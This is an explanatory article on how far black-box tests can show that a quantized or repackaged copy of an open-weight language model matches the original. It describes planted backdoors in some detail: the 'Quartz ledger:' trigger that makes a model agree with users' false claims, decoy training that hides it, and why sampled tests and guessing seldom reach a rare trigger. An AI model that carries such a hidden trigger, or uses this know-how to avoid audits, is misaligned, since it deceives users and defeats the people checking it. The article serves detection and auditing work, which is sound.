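# What Black-Box Tests Can and Cannot Show About Trigger-Conditioned Differences Between Model Versions

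## Model versions, triggers and what a tester can see

An open-weight language model is an AI system whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the system turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone can download the weights, alter them and publish the result, so a popular model soon exists in many versions, most of them made by people with no connection to the developer. Users tend to assume that a copy behaves like the original. A tester can check this by comparing both models' answers to the same prompts, but a copy can match the original on nearly every prompt and still behave differently on a rare kind of input.

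### Why one model has many versions

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them, as Microsoft explained in February 2026 in research on tampered models. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes them, and the fine-tuned model can run on the same code as before.

The most common reason for making a new version of a model is to make it smaller. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, takes up about 15 GiB at 16 bits per weight, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026). Many home computers cannot hold that in memory. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. The simplest formats in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary machines, divide the weights into blocks of 32, as *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes.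 Each block gets a scaling factor, and each weight is stored as a small whole number that the program multiplies by that factor when it runs the model. With a scaling factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3 and comes back as 0.03. Four bits allow only sixteen whole numbers, so nearly every weight in a 4-bit copy is slightly off, but the file is only a little over a quarter of its 16-bit size. Quantizing a model takes one command, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* made thirteen versions of the Llama model, from nominal 3-bit to 8-bit, by changing only the format name in that command.

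Other changes can leave the value of every weight as it was. Conversion rewrites the weights in a file format that a different program can read, such as GGUF, the format of llama.cpp. Resharding spreads the same weights over a different number of files. A publisher may also combine several kinds of change, for example by fine-tuning a model, converting it and then quantizing it.

Most of these versions pass through the Hugging Face Hub, an online library of models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than two million public models there, including over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. By the summer of 2026 the Qwen count had reached 151,448, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the Hub's download records from June 2020 to August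 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries, groups that specialise in quantizing, adapting and repackaging other developers' models. Three of these groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Among the most downloaded models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Copies are also copied in turn, and the figures in Constellation Research rank Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models. A download may therefore be several steps removed from the developer's own release.

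A tester can verify an exact copy of a model by comparing files byte for byte. This usually does not work for a quantized copy, because honest publishers who start from the same model rarely produce identical files. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 came from two or more independent publishers. The audit found 738 groups in which different publishers offered the same model in the same quantization format, and in 724 of them (98.1%) the publishers had no file in common.

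The files differ for ordinary reasons. Many publishers run sample text through the model to learn which weights matter most, then round those weights more carefully, so different sample text gives different rounding. Some publishers also keep certain tables at higher precision, or write the descriptive data at the start of the file in a different order. Wang and Buyya examined 23 pairs of files whose publishers had made different choices of this kind. In the parts they could line up, the median pair agreed on 81% of bytes. A mismatch between files is therefore normal and gives a tester almost no reason for suspicion, but it isn't reassuring either, because a tampered copy would also differ from the others.

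### The running example

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model at 16 bits (the original), and a third party publishes a 4-bit GGUF file that it describes as a quantized copy of that model (the candidate, or version under test). A tester gives both models the same 10,000 prompts, typical of what users type, and compares the answers. The wording sometimes differs, as expected from rounding, but the two models give the same facts, refuse the same requests and score about the same on standard test questions. The tester would now like to tell a client that the candidate is just the original at lower precision.

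This kind of comparison is an equivalence test. It covers the inputs the tester thought to include, and the client's users will type others.

### Trigger, payload and backdoor

A small, harmless model shows what such a test can miss. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities, including some in which the user suggests an answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito.

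The phrase is the trigger, the condition on the input that switches on different behavior. The payload is that behavior, here agreement with whatever the user has suggested. Khilar planted both on purpose, which makes them a backdoor.

Khilar also trained the model to answer honestly after decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that share a word with the trigger, so testing a phrase close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. Even with the exact trigger, the payload only shows when the user's suggestion is wrong. A tester who happened to use "Quartz ledger:" and correctly suggested Lima would get the answer Lima and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

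Khilar describes each model with two numbers:

- Attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts, as the fraction on which the model followed the user's wrong suggestion. A working backdoor scores close to 1.00.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Khilar measured it on 96 untriggered prompts and found about 0.88, which is also roughly where it stood without the backdoor. An attacker wants this number to stay put, since the model's owner would notice a fall.

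A tester can measure clean accuracy with any list of questions, but needs the trigger to measure attack success rate. In the running example, the tester finds that the candidate matches the original's clean accuracy on standard questions, but the candidate could still have an attack success rate of 1.00. Neither measure reflects how often the trigger appears in use. The trigger rate, *p*, is the probability that a prompt drawn from a given distribution contains the trigger. It determines how likely a test of 10,000 prompts is to include the trigger.

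Trigger rates can vary enormously, because almost anything can serve as a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that studied backdoors, which it calls "trojans". One language model gave harmful answers when a prompt ended in "CalatheaOrnata", which ordinary users would almost never type. Two others became condescending in response to a single English word, "thick" in one model and "seriously" in the other, and a large sample of everyday prompts could well contain either. In the programme's image models, some triggers were colored patches that worked only in one part of the picture or only in one color. A trigger can therefore be a combination of common conditions that seldom occur together.

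A backdoor of Khilar's kind is a conditional rule that the model has learned and that is stored in its weights. It involves no malicious code, and the same code runs copies with and without the backdoor. Attackers can also hide malware in a model's files, but Microsoft treats that as a familiar software problem, for which malware scanners are the first line of defense.

### Differences that nobody planted

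Conditional behavior can also arise by accident. If the cows in a set of training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a model may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts "natural" trojans. In their chapter on image models, they prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

In that chapter, the researchers fine-tuned an image model on more than a million satellite pictures in about 60 categories, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then checked whether its error rate within a category depended on conditions such as cloud cover or time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at all other hours by 14.3 standard errors. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, which exaggerates the figure, but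 chance alone is very unlikely to produce one that large. The hour may well be a proxy for something else, such as the region under the satellite at that time, and the report calls the analysis exploratory. Still, the model's reliability depended on a condition that nobody had chosen, and its overall accuracy did not reveal this.

There is less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan in a language model as a pattern in untampered training data that acts as a "proxy trigger" for unwanted behavior. But they found very few earlier studies of these, and their own experiments on language models used planted backdoors.

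Comparing two versions will not reveal an accidental shortcut that the original learned in training, because every faithful copy inherits it and makes the same mistake. A new difference can appear only when somebody changes the weights, for instance by fine-tuning on narrow data or by rounding that happens to damage the model's handling of an unusual kind of text. Microsoft also notes that "benign failures" can make a model act as if it had a backdoor. A tester may not be able to distinguish an accident from an attack by the outputs alone. Attacks can be harder to find, however, because an attacker can deliberately choose a rare trigger.

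### Levels of access

What a tester can find depends on what the tester can see. Four situations cover most cases.

| What the tester has | What it allows | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading answers | A hosted service that returns only text |
| Text with token probabilities | Also seeing how likely the model rated each possible next token | A hosted service that returns probabilities |
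| The candidate's weights | Also running the model without limits and inspecting its internal calculations | A download whose original is unknown or out of reach |
| Both sets of weights | Also subtracting one set from the other | A download whose original is public |

Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, sometimes with token probabilities. White-box access means reading the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead puts token probabilities in a "grey-box" class between the two. The paper is about outside evaluators who examine a company's own new model, where there is no copy to check, and its scheme has no class for a tester who holds two sets of weights.

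A tester learns more from each prompt when token probabilities are visible. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("Quartz ledger:" is four tokens in Khilar's model), and a language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. Suppose the original gives "Lima" a probability of 0.97 and the candidate gives it 0.90. The printed answers match, so only the probabilities show that the models differ. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator can use these probabilities to estimate a model's behavior directly, without asking the same question many times. The probabilities still cover only the prompts that the tester chose to send.

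A tester who has the candidate's weights can look for signs of a trigger inside the model. Microsoft's backdoor scanner does this, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through a hosted service. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which interventions on a model's internals brought out behavior that had never appeared under prompting.

A tester who has both sets of weights can compute the weight difference by subtracting the original's weights from the candidate's, matrix by matrix. For a plain fine-tune, this difference shows exactly what the fine-tuning changed, and Khilar's method for recovering triggers starts from it. With a 4-bit candidate, the tester first has to convert the small whole numbers back into ordinary weights. The difference then contains a rounding error in almost every entry, mixed in with any other changes the third party may have made.

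The running example favors the tester because the original is public and the third party has named it. Testers often have less information. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace, among other things, which models derived from which, because the Hub's records often omit this. A candidate may also descend from a fine-tune that its maker never released.

In each of these situations, the question is what the tester can rule out. A careless test can easily miss a difference, so finding none is not enough to rule one out. The tester also needs an argument that the test would have revealed a trigger if there were one, and how strong that argument can be depends on the level of access.

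## What passing an equivalence test means

The tester in the running example wants to report that the candidate is the same model as the original, only rounded. "The same model" can mean several things, and comparing answers can support only the weaker meanings.

### Four senses of "the same model"

The strictest sense is identical files, which a tester can confirm without running either model.

In a weaker sense, two models are equivalent if they give each possible answer the same probability for every prompt. A resharded copy can meet this standard although its files differ from the original's. In practice the standard needs some tolerance, because the same model does not always compute exactly the same probabilities for the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy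 the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always picked the most likely token, and still produced 80 different answers.

Having the same output distribution over a set of prompts is a weaker condition still. The tester chooses some prompts, or a rule for drawing them, and checks only whether the two models answer those prompts alike. A candidate might behave exactly like the original unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the trigger in Khilar's model. The two models would then have the same output distribution on any set of prompts without that phrase, even though they do not behave identically on every input.

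In the weakest sense, two models are equivalent if they have similar benchmark scores. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong and averages the results, so two models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right may fail on different ones. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on some task. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Models can also be wrong in different ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared two versions of a Llama model that both did badly on programming tasks. One wrote incorrect code, and the other wrote strings like "simulation!!!!!!!!".

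The comparison of facts, refusals and test scores in the running example is mostly of this weakest kind. Several published tests make a stronger comparison, between output distributions.

### Comparing samples of answers

Most of these tests come from research on hosted services, where a customer who pays for a named model wants to know whether the provider has quietly swapped in a cheaper one. The same methods work on a downloaded model, which the tester can query as often as they like.

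Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the models do not differ in the way being tested. The tester calculates the probability of answers at least as different as the observed ones if that claim were true, and rejects the claim if the probability is low, usually below 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the models do differ.

Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, set the pattern. Its null hypothesis is that both models have the same distribution of answers over a chosen distribution of prompts. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from each model and estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

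MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the original to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the candidate, and E stands for the average over answers and prompts. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues chose a simple string kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

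k(y, z) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = zᵢ}

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the original agree at 12 positions, two from the candidate also agree at 12, and an answer from the original agrees with one from the candidate at 10. Ignoring a scaling factor, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If the models were the same, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the MMD would be near zero. To check whether chance could explain a value of 4, the tester can pool all the answers, relabel them at random as "original" or "candidate", recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the tester rejects the null.

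Gao and colleagues tried this test on requests to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with about ten answers per snippet from each model. Its median power to detect several kinds of quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and the test flagged 11.

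With the string kernel, the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one model answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while another is equally split between "red pear" and "green apple". The models never give the same answer, but both use each word equally often in each position, so the MMD is exactly zero. The test can therefore miss a difference even on the prompts it uses.

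The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the candidate, but the tester must be able to run the original and see its token probabilities. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, state the null hypothesis that, for every possible prompt, the two models have the same distribution of answers. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with the original and gets one from the candidate. The tester scores each answer by how far down the original's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall, so an answer with many unlikely words gets a high score. If the candidate's answer scores higher than 37 of the original's 100, its rank is 0.37. When the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard measure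 of how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 real user prompts per test. They had a quantized model answer a varying share of the prompts, from none to all, and averaged the test's power over those shares. A test that produced only false alarms would average about 0.05. The averages for 4-bit versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64. The 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral both averaged 0.049, so the test could not detect them, and 8-bit Llama averaged only 0.13.

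### Using probabilities and random seeds

A tester who can see the candidate's token probabilities can detect far smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send each model the one-letter prompt "x" ten times and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which vary slightly between runs because of numerical noise. They average each token's log probabilities for each model, then take the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages. They test whether this difference is significant by shuffling the model labels, as in model equality testing. The null hypothesis is that both models have the same distribution of first-token log probabilities on that prompt.

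This was enough to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Chauvin and colleagues also deleted weights from five small models to find the smallest change each method could reliably detect. Log-probability tracking could detect the loss of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing worked reliably only when half the weights were deleted. All the methods had more trouble detecting LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, 16 steps of LoRA changed the weights less than a thousandth as much as 16 ordinary steps did.

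One letter can reveal a change because ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly all the weights slightly, which affects even answers unrelated to the training data. The method shows that something has changed, but not what.

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, gets more out of ordinary text by removing the randomness. A language model normally picks tokens with the help of random numbers, and a starting value called a seed determines what those numbers are. If both sides use the same seed, the original should pick almost exactly the same tokens as an honest copy. Karvonen and colleagues work with a common procedure in which the program adds a random number to each token's raw score and picks the highest total. At each position in the text, they compare the token that the provider reported, c, with the token that the trusted original would have picked, v:

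score = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here ℓ is the original's raw score for a token, g is the shared random number for it, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the text is. The score is zero when the tokens match. Numerical noise could easily account for the switch if v has a total of 12.4 and c has 12.3, but probably not if c has only 9.0.

The null hypothesis is that the provider followed an agreed specification (weights, precision, temperature, seed) and that any mismatches are noise. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched between honest parties. The tests could detect a 4-bit replacement model almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. They usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text (its "KV cache") in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues explain that detection takes so many tokens because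 an altered model often writes exactly what the correct one would have written, which provides no evidence against it. A candidate with a backdoor could produce such text on every prompt that lacks the trigger.

### When an honest copy fails

None of these four tests fits the running example directly, because rounding makes even an untampered 4-bit copy differ from the original. The claim that there is no difference is therefore false whether or not someone tampered with the copy, and a sensitive enough test will reject it in both cases.

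The tester could instead quantize the original themselves and compare the candidate with the result. This removes much but not all of the difference, since publishers round differently. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of a Qwen model, made with different quantization methods, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong.

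Small details of how someone runs a model can also cause a rejection. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, model equality testing always rejected one hosted copy of Mistral because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test rejected that copy only about a fifth of the time.

Two tests from 2026 try to ignore harmless differences of this kind. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools models choose when they work as agents. Each model attempts 20 tasks 50 times each, and every task offers several tools that would work equally well, such as three email services. The null hypothesis is that both models choose tools with the same frequencies. The test distinguished all 630 possible pairs of 36 models, some of them closely related. Wang and colleagues then added a hidden instruction to five models without changing their weights.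 In the mildest case, the instruction was a single blank space. In 15 such comparisons, model equality testing wrongly reported a different model ten times, the rank-based test eight times and AgentProv once.

AgentProv makes fewer false accusations because it ignores nearly everything the model writes. A copy that picks the same tools as the original but agrees with false statements after a trigger phrase would pass. Wang and colleagues call a passing result strong evidence of identity, "not a complete identity certificate".

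Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, widen the null hypothesis instead. Their null is that some legitimate setup of the claimed model produced the answers, since an honest provider may choose its own temperature, penalize repetition or round the weights. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and uses the original model to measure how surprising each answer is. The auditor then adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, as a different temperature would, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. To set the limit on that count, the auditor runs 16 to 19 legitimate setups, some with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and takes the most permissive result.

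The test works well for its purpose. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest services in the study. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, it flagged services with 4-bit weights in under 2% of audits, so an honest candidate in the running example would probably pass.

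A tampered model might also pass an equivalence test. In all four main setups, Mei and colleagues tolerate at least five very surprising answers out of 200. If the trigger were in one of the 200 prompts and the payload produced one bizarre answer, the verdict would not change. A tester who read the answers one by one might notice it, but a test that pools them is designed to detect a pattern across many prompts.

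Which differences to tolerate is partly a matter of judgment. Karvonen and colleagues found that one popular program for running models, used honestly, made a large Qwen model diverge about as much as the 8-bit cache did. They excluded that program from the range they treated as normal and noted that users must decide whether such a gap is acceptable.

### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

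A candidate passes any of these tests when the tester fails to reject the null hypothesis. That can happen because the models are the same or because the test was too weak to detect a difference. With two prompts, hardly any tester would find a difference between two similar models.

Mei and colleagues adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to their own wide range of legitimate setups, then had a closely related model answer 10% of 200 requests. Both tests had zero power in the reported settings. The tests were not designed for these conditions, but an auditor using either one in this form would have passed every service that made this substitution, so a pass would have been no evidence that a service was honest.

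Statisticians have a different procedure for showing that two things are nearly the same, and they reserve the name "equivalence test" for it. The name "margin test" will keep it apart from output comparisons in general. It reverses the burden of proof. Let Δ be the true difference between the models, for example in accuracy, and let *m* be the largest difference that the tester is willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is now that the models differ by at least that much:

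H₀: |Δ| ≥ m

The tester has to gather enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the versions differ by at least m in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately whether the difference is above −m and whether it is below +m. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) expresses the same test using a confidence interval. At the usual 5% level, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

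Suppose the original and the candidate have the same observed accuracy, but one is right and the other wrong on 12% of questions, the median in Singh's collection. With 500 questions, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −2.5 to +2.5 points. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but it is too wide to show that the models are within two points of each other. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows to about ±0.6 points, and the tester can claim equivalence within one point.

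Singh gives a formula for the number of questions to plan for, where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

The constant 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. Singh intends 0.842 to give an 80% chance of declaring it when the true difference is zero, but the actual chance is about 60%, because the interval can extend past the margin at either end. An 80% chance requires 1.282. For d = 0.12 and a margin of two points, that raises the number of questions, n, from 1,855 to about 2,570. Halving the margin quadruples either figure. If the true difference is not zero, an 80% chance requires even more questions.

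The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose one wide enough for almost any result to pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five percentage points and also reported results at three and seven, so readers could see how much the choice mattered. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

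A margin test is an improvement because a pass is positive evidence of equivalence. But it is evidence about an average, which a rare trigger barely changes. If two models behave identically except when the trigger appears, their accuracies can differ by at most the trigger rate *p*. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the payload ruins every answer to those prompts. Overall accuracy then falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the models are equivalent within a one-point margin even though the attack success rate is 1.00.

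### A verdict about the prompts sampled

The tests differ in what they measure, but in each of them somebody first had to choose some prompts.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Prompts and queries | Smallest change it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Same distribution of answers over the chosen prompts | 25 text snippets, about 10 answers each per model | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
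| Rank-based uniformity test | Same distribution of answers on every prompt | 100 user prompts, one answer each from the candidate and 100 from the original | 4-bit rounding, with 8-bit mostly missed |
| Log-probability tracking | Same first-token log probabilities on one prompt | The letter "x", 10 queries per model | One step of fine-tuning |
| DiFR | Output follows the specification, apart from numerical noise | Chat prompts with a shared seed, 300 to 5,000 tokens of output | An 8-bit cache |
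| API-TAIL | Some legitimate setup of the original wrote the answers | 200 prompts, one answer each | An unrelated model answering 5% of requests, more than half the time |
| AgentProv | Same choice of tools | 20 tasks, 50 queries each | A swap between models of one family |

The null hypothesis of the rank-based test covers every prompt, which makes a pass sound stronger than it is. Rejecting the null is informative because a difference on any prompt refutes a claim about all of them, but failing to reject it gives no information about prompts outside the sample. Suppose one copy is faithful and another matches it on all 100 sampled prompts but differs elsewhere. Both copies' answers to the sampled prompts have the same distribution, so no statistic computed from those answers can tell the copies apart. The same applies to the 10,000 prompts in the running example, unless one of them contains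 the trigger.

The choice of prompts also affects how well a test detects changes that are not rare. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) studies what a tester can learn from text alone when the temperature is close to zero, so that the model nearly always writes its top choice. A small change in the weights won't alter the answer if "Lima" is far more likely than every other token, but even a tiny change can alter the answers if two tokens are tied. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the evidence from a small change falls to nothing for prompts with a clear winner and, for almost any change, grows without limit for prompts with a tie. Its test finds near-ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier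 text-only methods.

A tester might catch a tampered copy without ever sending the trigger, because planting a backdoor usually means fine-tuning, and fine-tuning has side effects. For example, when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

This is a good reason to run a sensitive test on a copy that is supposed to match the original exactly. If a 16-bit conversion gives clearly different probabilities on the same software and hardware, the publisher should explain the difference. The argument is much weaker for the 4-bit candidate, because rounding also changes answers to ordinary prompts, and the side effects of a small amount of fine-tuning may be hard to distinguish from rounding errors. Even visible side effects would not show that the fine-tuning was harmful, since harmless fine-tuning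 has them too.

The tests also assume a particular kind of opponent, one who substitutes a different model to save money. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models from about 120 one-word answers, using the numbers, colors and animals they tend to give when asked for a random one. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method wrongly rejects 10.6% of honest models and wrongly accepts 10.6% of impostors. Bruckner argues that a cheat who could match the real model's answers on arbitrary prompts of this kind would in effect be running the real model. That is reasonable when the cheat wants to save money, since running the real model is the expense they hoped to avoid. But someone who plants a trigger can start from the real model and keep nearly all of its behavior, including the numbers it tends to pick.

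## Why random sampling misses a rare trigger

A test on 10,000 ordinary prompts will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. This follows from three premises:

1. Where the trigger is absent, the tampered copy behaves like an honest copy.
2. Test prompts rarely contain the trigger.
3. The tester does not know the trigger, so they cannot include it more often.

In the running example, an honest copy means an untampered 4-bit copy, not the 16-bit original.

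A tester who knew the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" could expose Khilar's model by using it in one or two questions that suggest a wrong answer, but a tester who didn't know the phrase would have to rely on chance.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, combine the first two premises in a definition. They write f for the original function, f* for the backdoored one and x* for the trigger input, and require that

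P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

Here x is a random input and ε is a small number. However small ε is, the backdoored function's output on x* always differs from the original function's.

### The chance of missing the trigger

Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from typical user traffic, and each contains the trigger with probability p. A single prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n of them lack it with probability

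(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is close to e^(−np), so the result depends on np, the number of triggered prompts expected in the sample. If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, np is 0.01, and the chance that the trigger appears at least once is about 1%. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs about 3/p prompts, or 3 million.

| Trigger rate | Chance that 10,000 prompts include the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
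|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

A sample of 10,000 prompts is therefore quite likely to include a fairly common trigger, such as an everyday English word. A higher chance of including the trigger takes relatively few extra prompts. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that for a trigger rate of one in 1,000, a 95% chance takes 2,996 prompts and a 99% chance takes 4,606. Rarity matters more, because a trigger ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. At ten answers a second, 3 million prompts take about three and a half days, which a determined tester could manage, but 3 billion would take more than nine years.

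### What a clean run rules out

Testers rarely know p, but they can run the calculation backwards. After n prompts without a difference, the tester asks how large p could be before such a clean run becomes unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not show that the treatment never causes the effect, and gives 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval when there are more than 30 participants. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a formula that also allows for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is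 about 4.6/n.

If 10,000 random prompts produce no differing answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of differing answers is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million requests. If the true rate were 100 per million, more than a third of testers who tried 10,000 prompts would see no difference.

In practice the limit is often weaker than that, because the rule of three limits only the rate of differences that the tester would notice. Khilar's trigger, for example, has no visible effect when the user's suggestion is correct. If only a quarter of triggered prompts produced a noticeable difference, the trigger could appear in up to 1,200 prompts per million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and the same question applies to tests for differences between model versions.

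The formula also assumes independent prompts. A tester who writes 100 templates and fills each with 100 different names has 10,000 prompts, but for a trigger that depends on the wording of the template, the sample size is closer to 100 and the limit is about 3%.

### A limit on every test

A better way of comparing the answers would not help much. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting an honest copy. For any test, the probability of rejecting the tampered copy is at most α + np.

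To see why, imagine running the test on an honest copy and on the tampered copy, with the same prompts and the same random numbers. If no prompt contains the trigger, the two copies give identical answers, and the tester reaches the same verdict on both. The tester can therefore reject the tampered copy only if they would also have rejected the honest one, or if at least one prompt contained the trigger. The probability of the former is α. The probability of the latter is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual prompts, which is np. Adding the two gives

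P(reject the tampered copy) ≤ α + np

If one in a million randomly sampled prompts contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 6% chance of detecting a copy that responds to it. Rejecting 5% of all copies at random, without looking at their answers, would give a 5% chance.

The proof holds however the tester compares the answers, whether with a test that pools them all, a margin test or an expert who reads every one. Asking each prompt ten times does not help, because the sample still has only 10,000 chances to include the trigger. The limit also holds for a tester who sees token probabilities, as long as the tampered copy's probabilities match the honest copy's wherever the trigger is absent.

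When np is greater than 1, the formula no longer limits the chance of detection, but a test may still miss the difference even if it includes the trigger, as API-TAIL might.

The formula must include the false-alarm rate because a tester can always catch more tampered copies by rejecting more copies of every kind, so a high detection rate alone means little. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observe that almost all published defenses report results only on backdoored models and omit false alarms.

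Pichler and colleagues also prove a similar limit for a different problem, deciding whether someone has poisoned a model's training data. They allow the detector to see the data and to know exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed. If the data are equally likely to be clean or poisoned, the detector's probability of error is still at least

1/2 − (γN/2) × TV

N is the number of training examples, and γ is the share the attacker poisoned. TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples, which runs from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. With 1,000 training examples, 0.01% of them poisoned, the detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. If half of all copies are tampered with, the limit for testing a copy, α + np, implies an error rate of at least 1/2 − np/2, which has the same form as the detector's limit.

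### Guessing the trigger

A tester could try one phrase after another instead of sampling ordinary traffic. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the 49,152-token vocabulary of Khilar's model allows almost six million trillion phrases of that length.

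Most of these are gibberish, and an attacker might well prefer a readable trigger. Suppose the tester assumes the trigger is two words followed by a colon, with both words from a list of 10,000. That leaves 100 million phrases, and 10,000 guesses cover only 0.01% of them. Khilar suggests that fine-tuning a model on one trigger probably makes close variants work too, which would improve the tester's odds somewhat.

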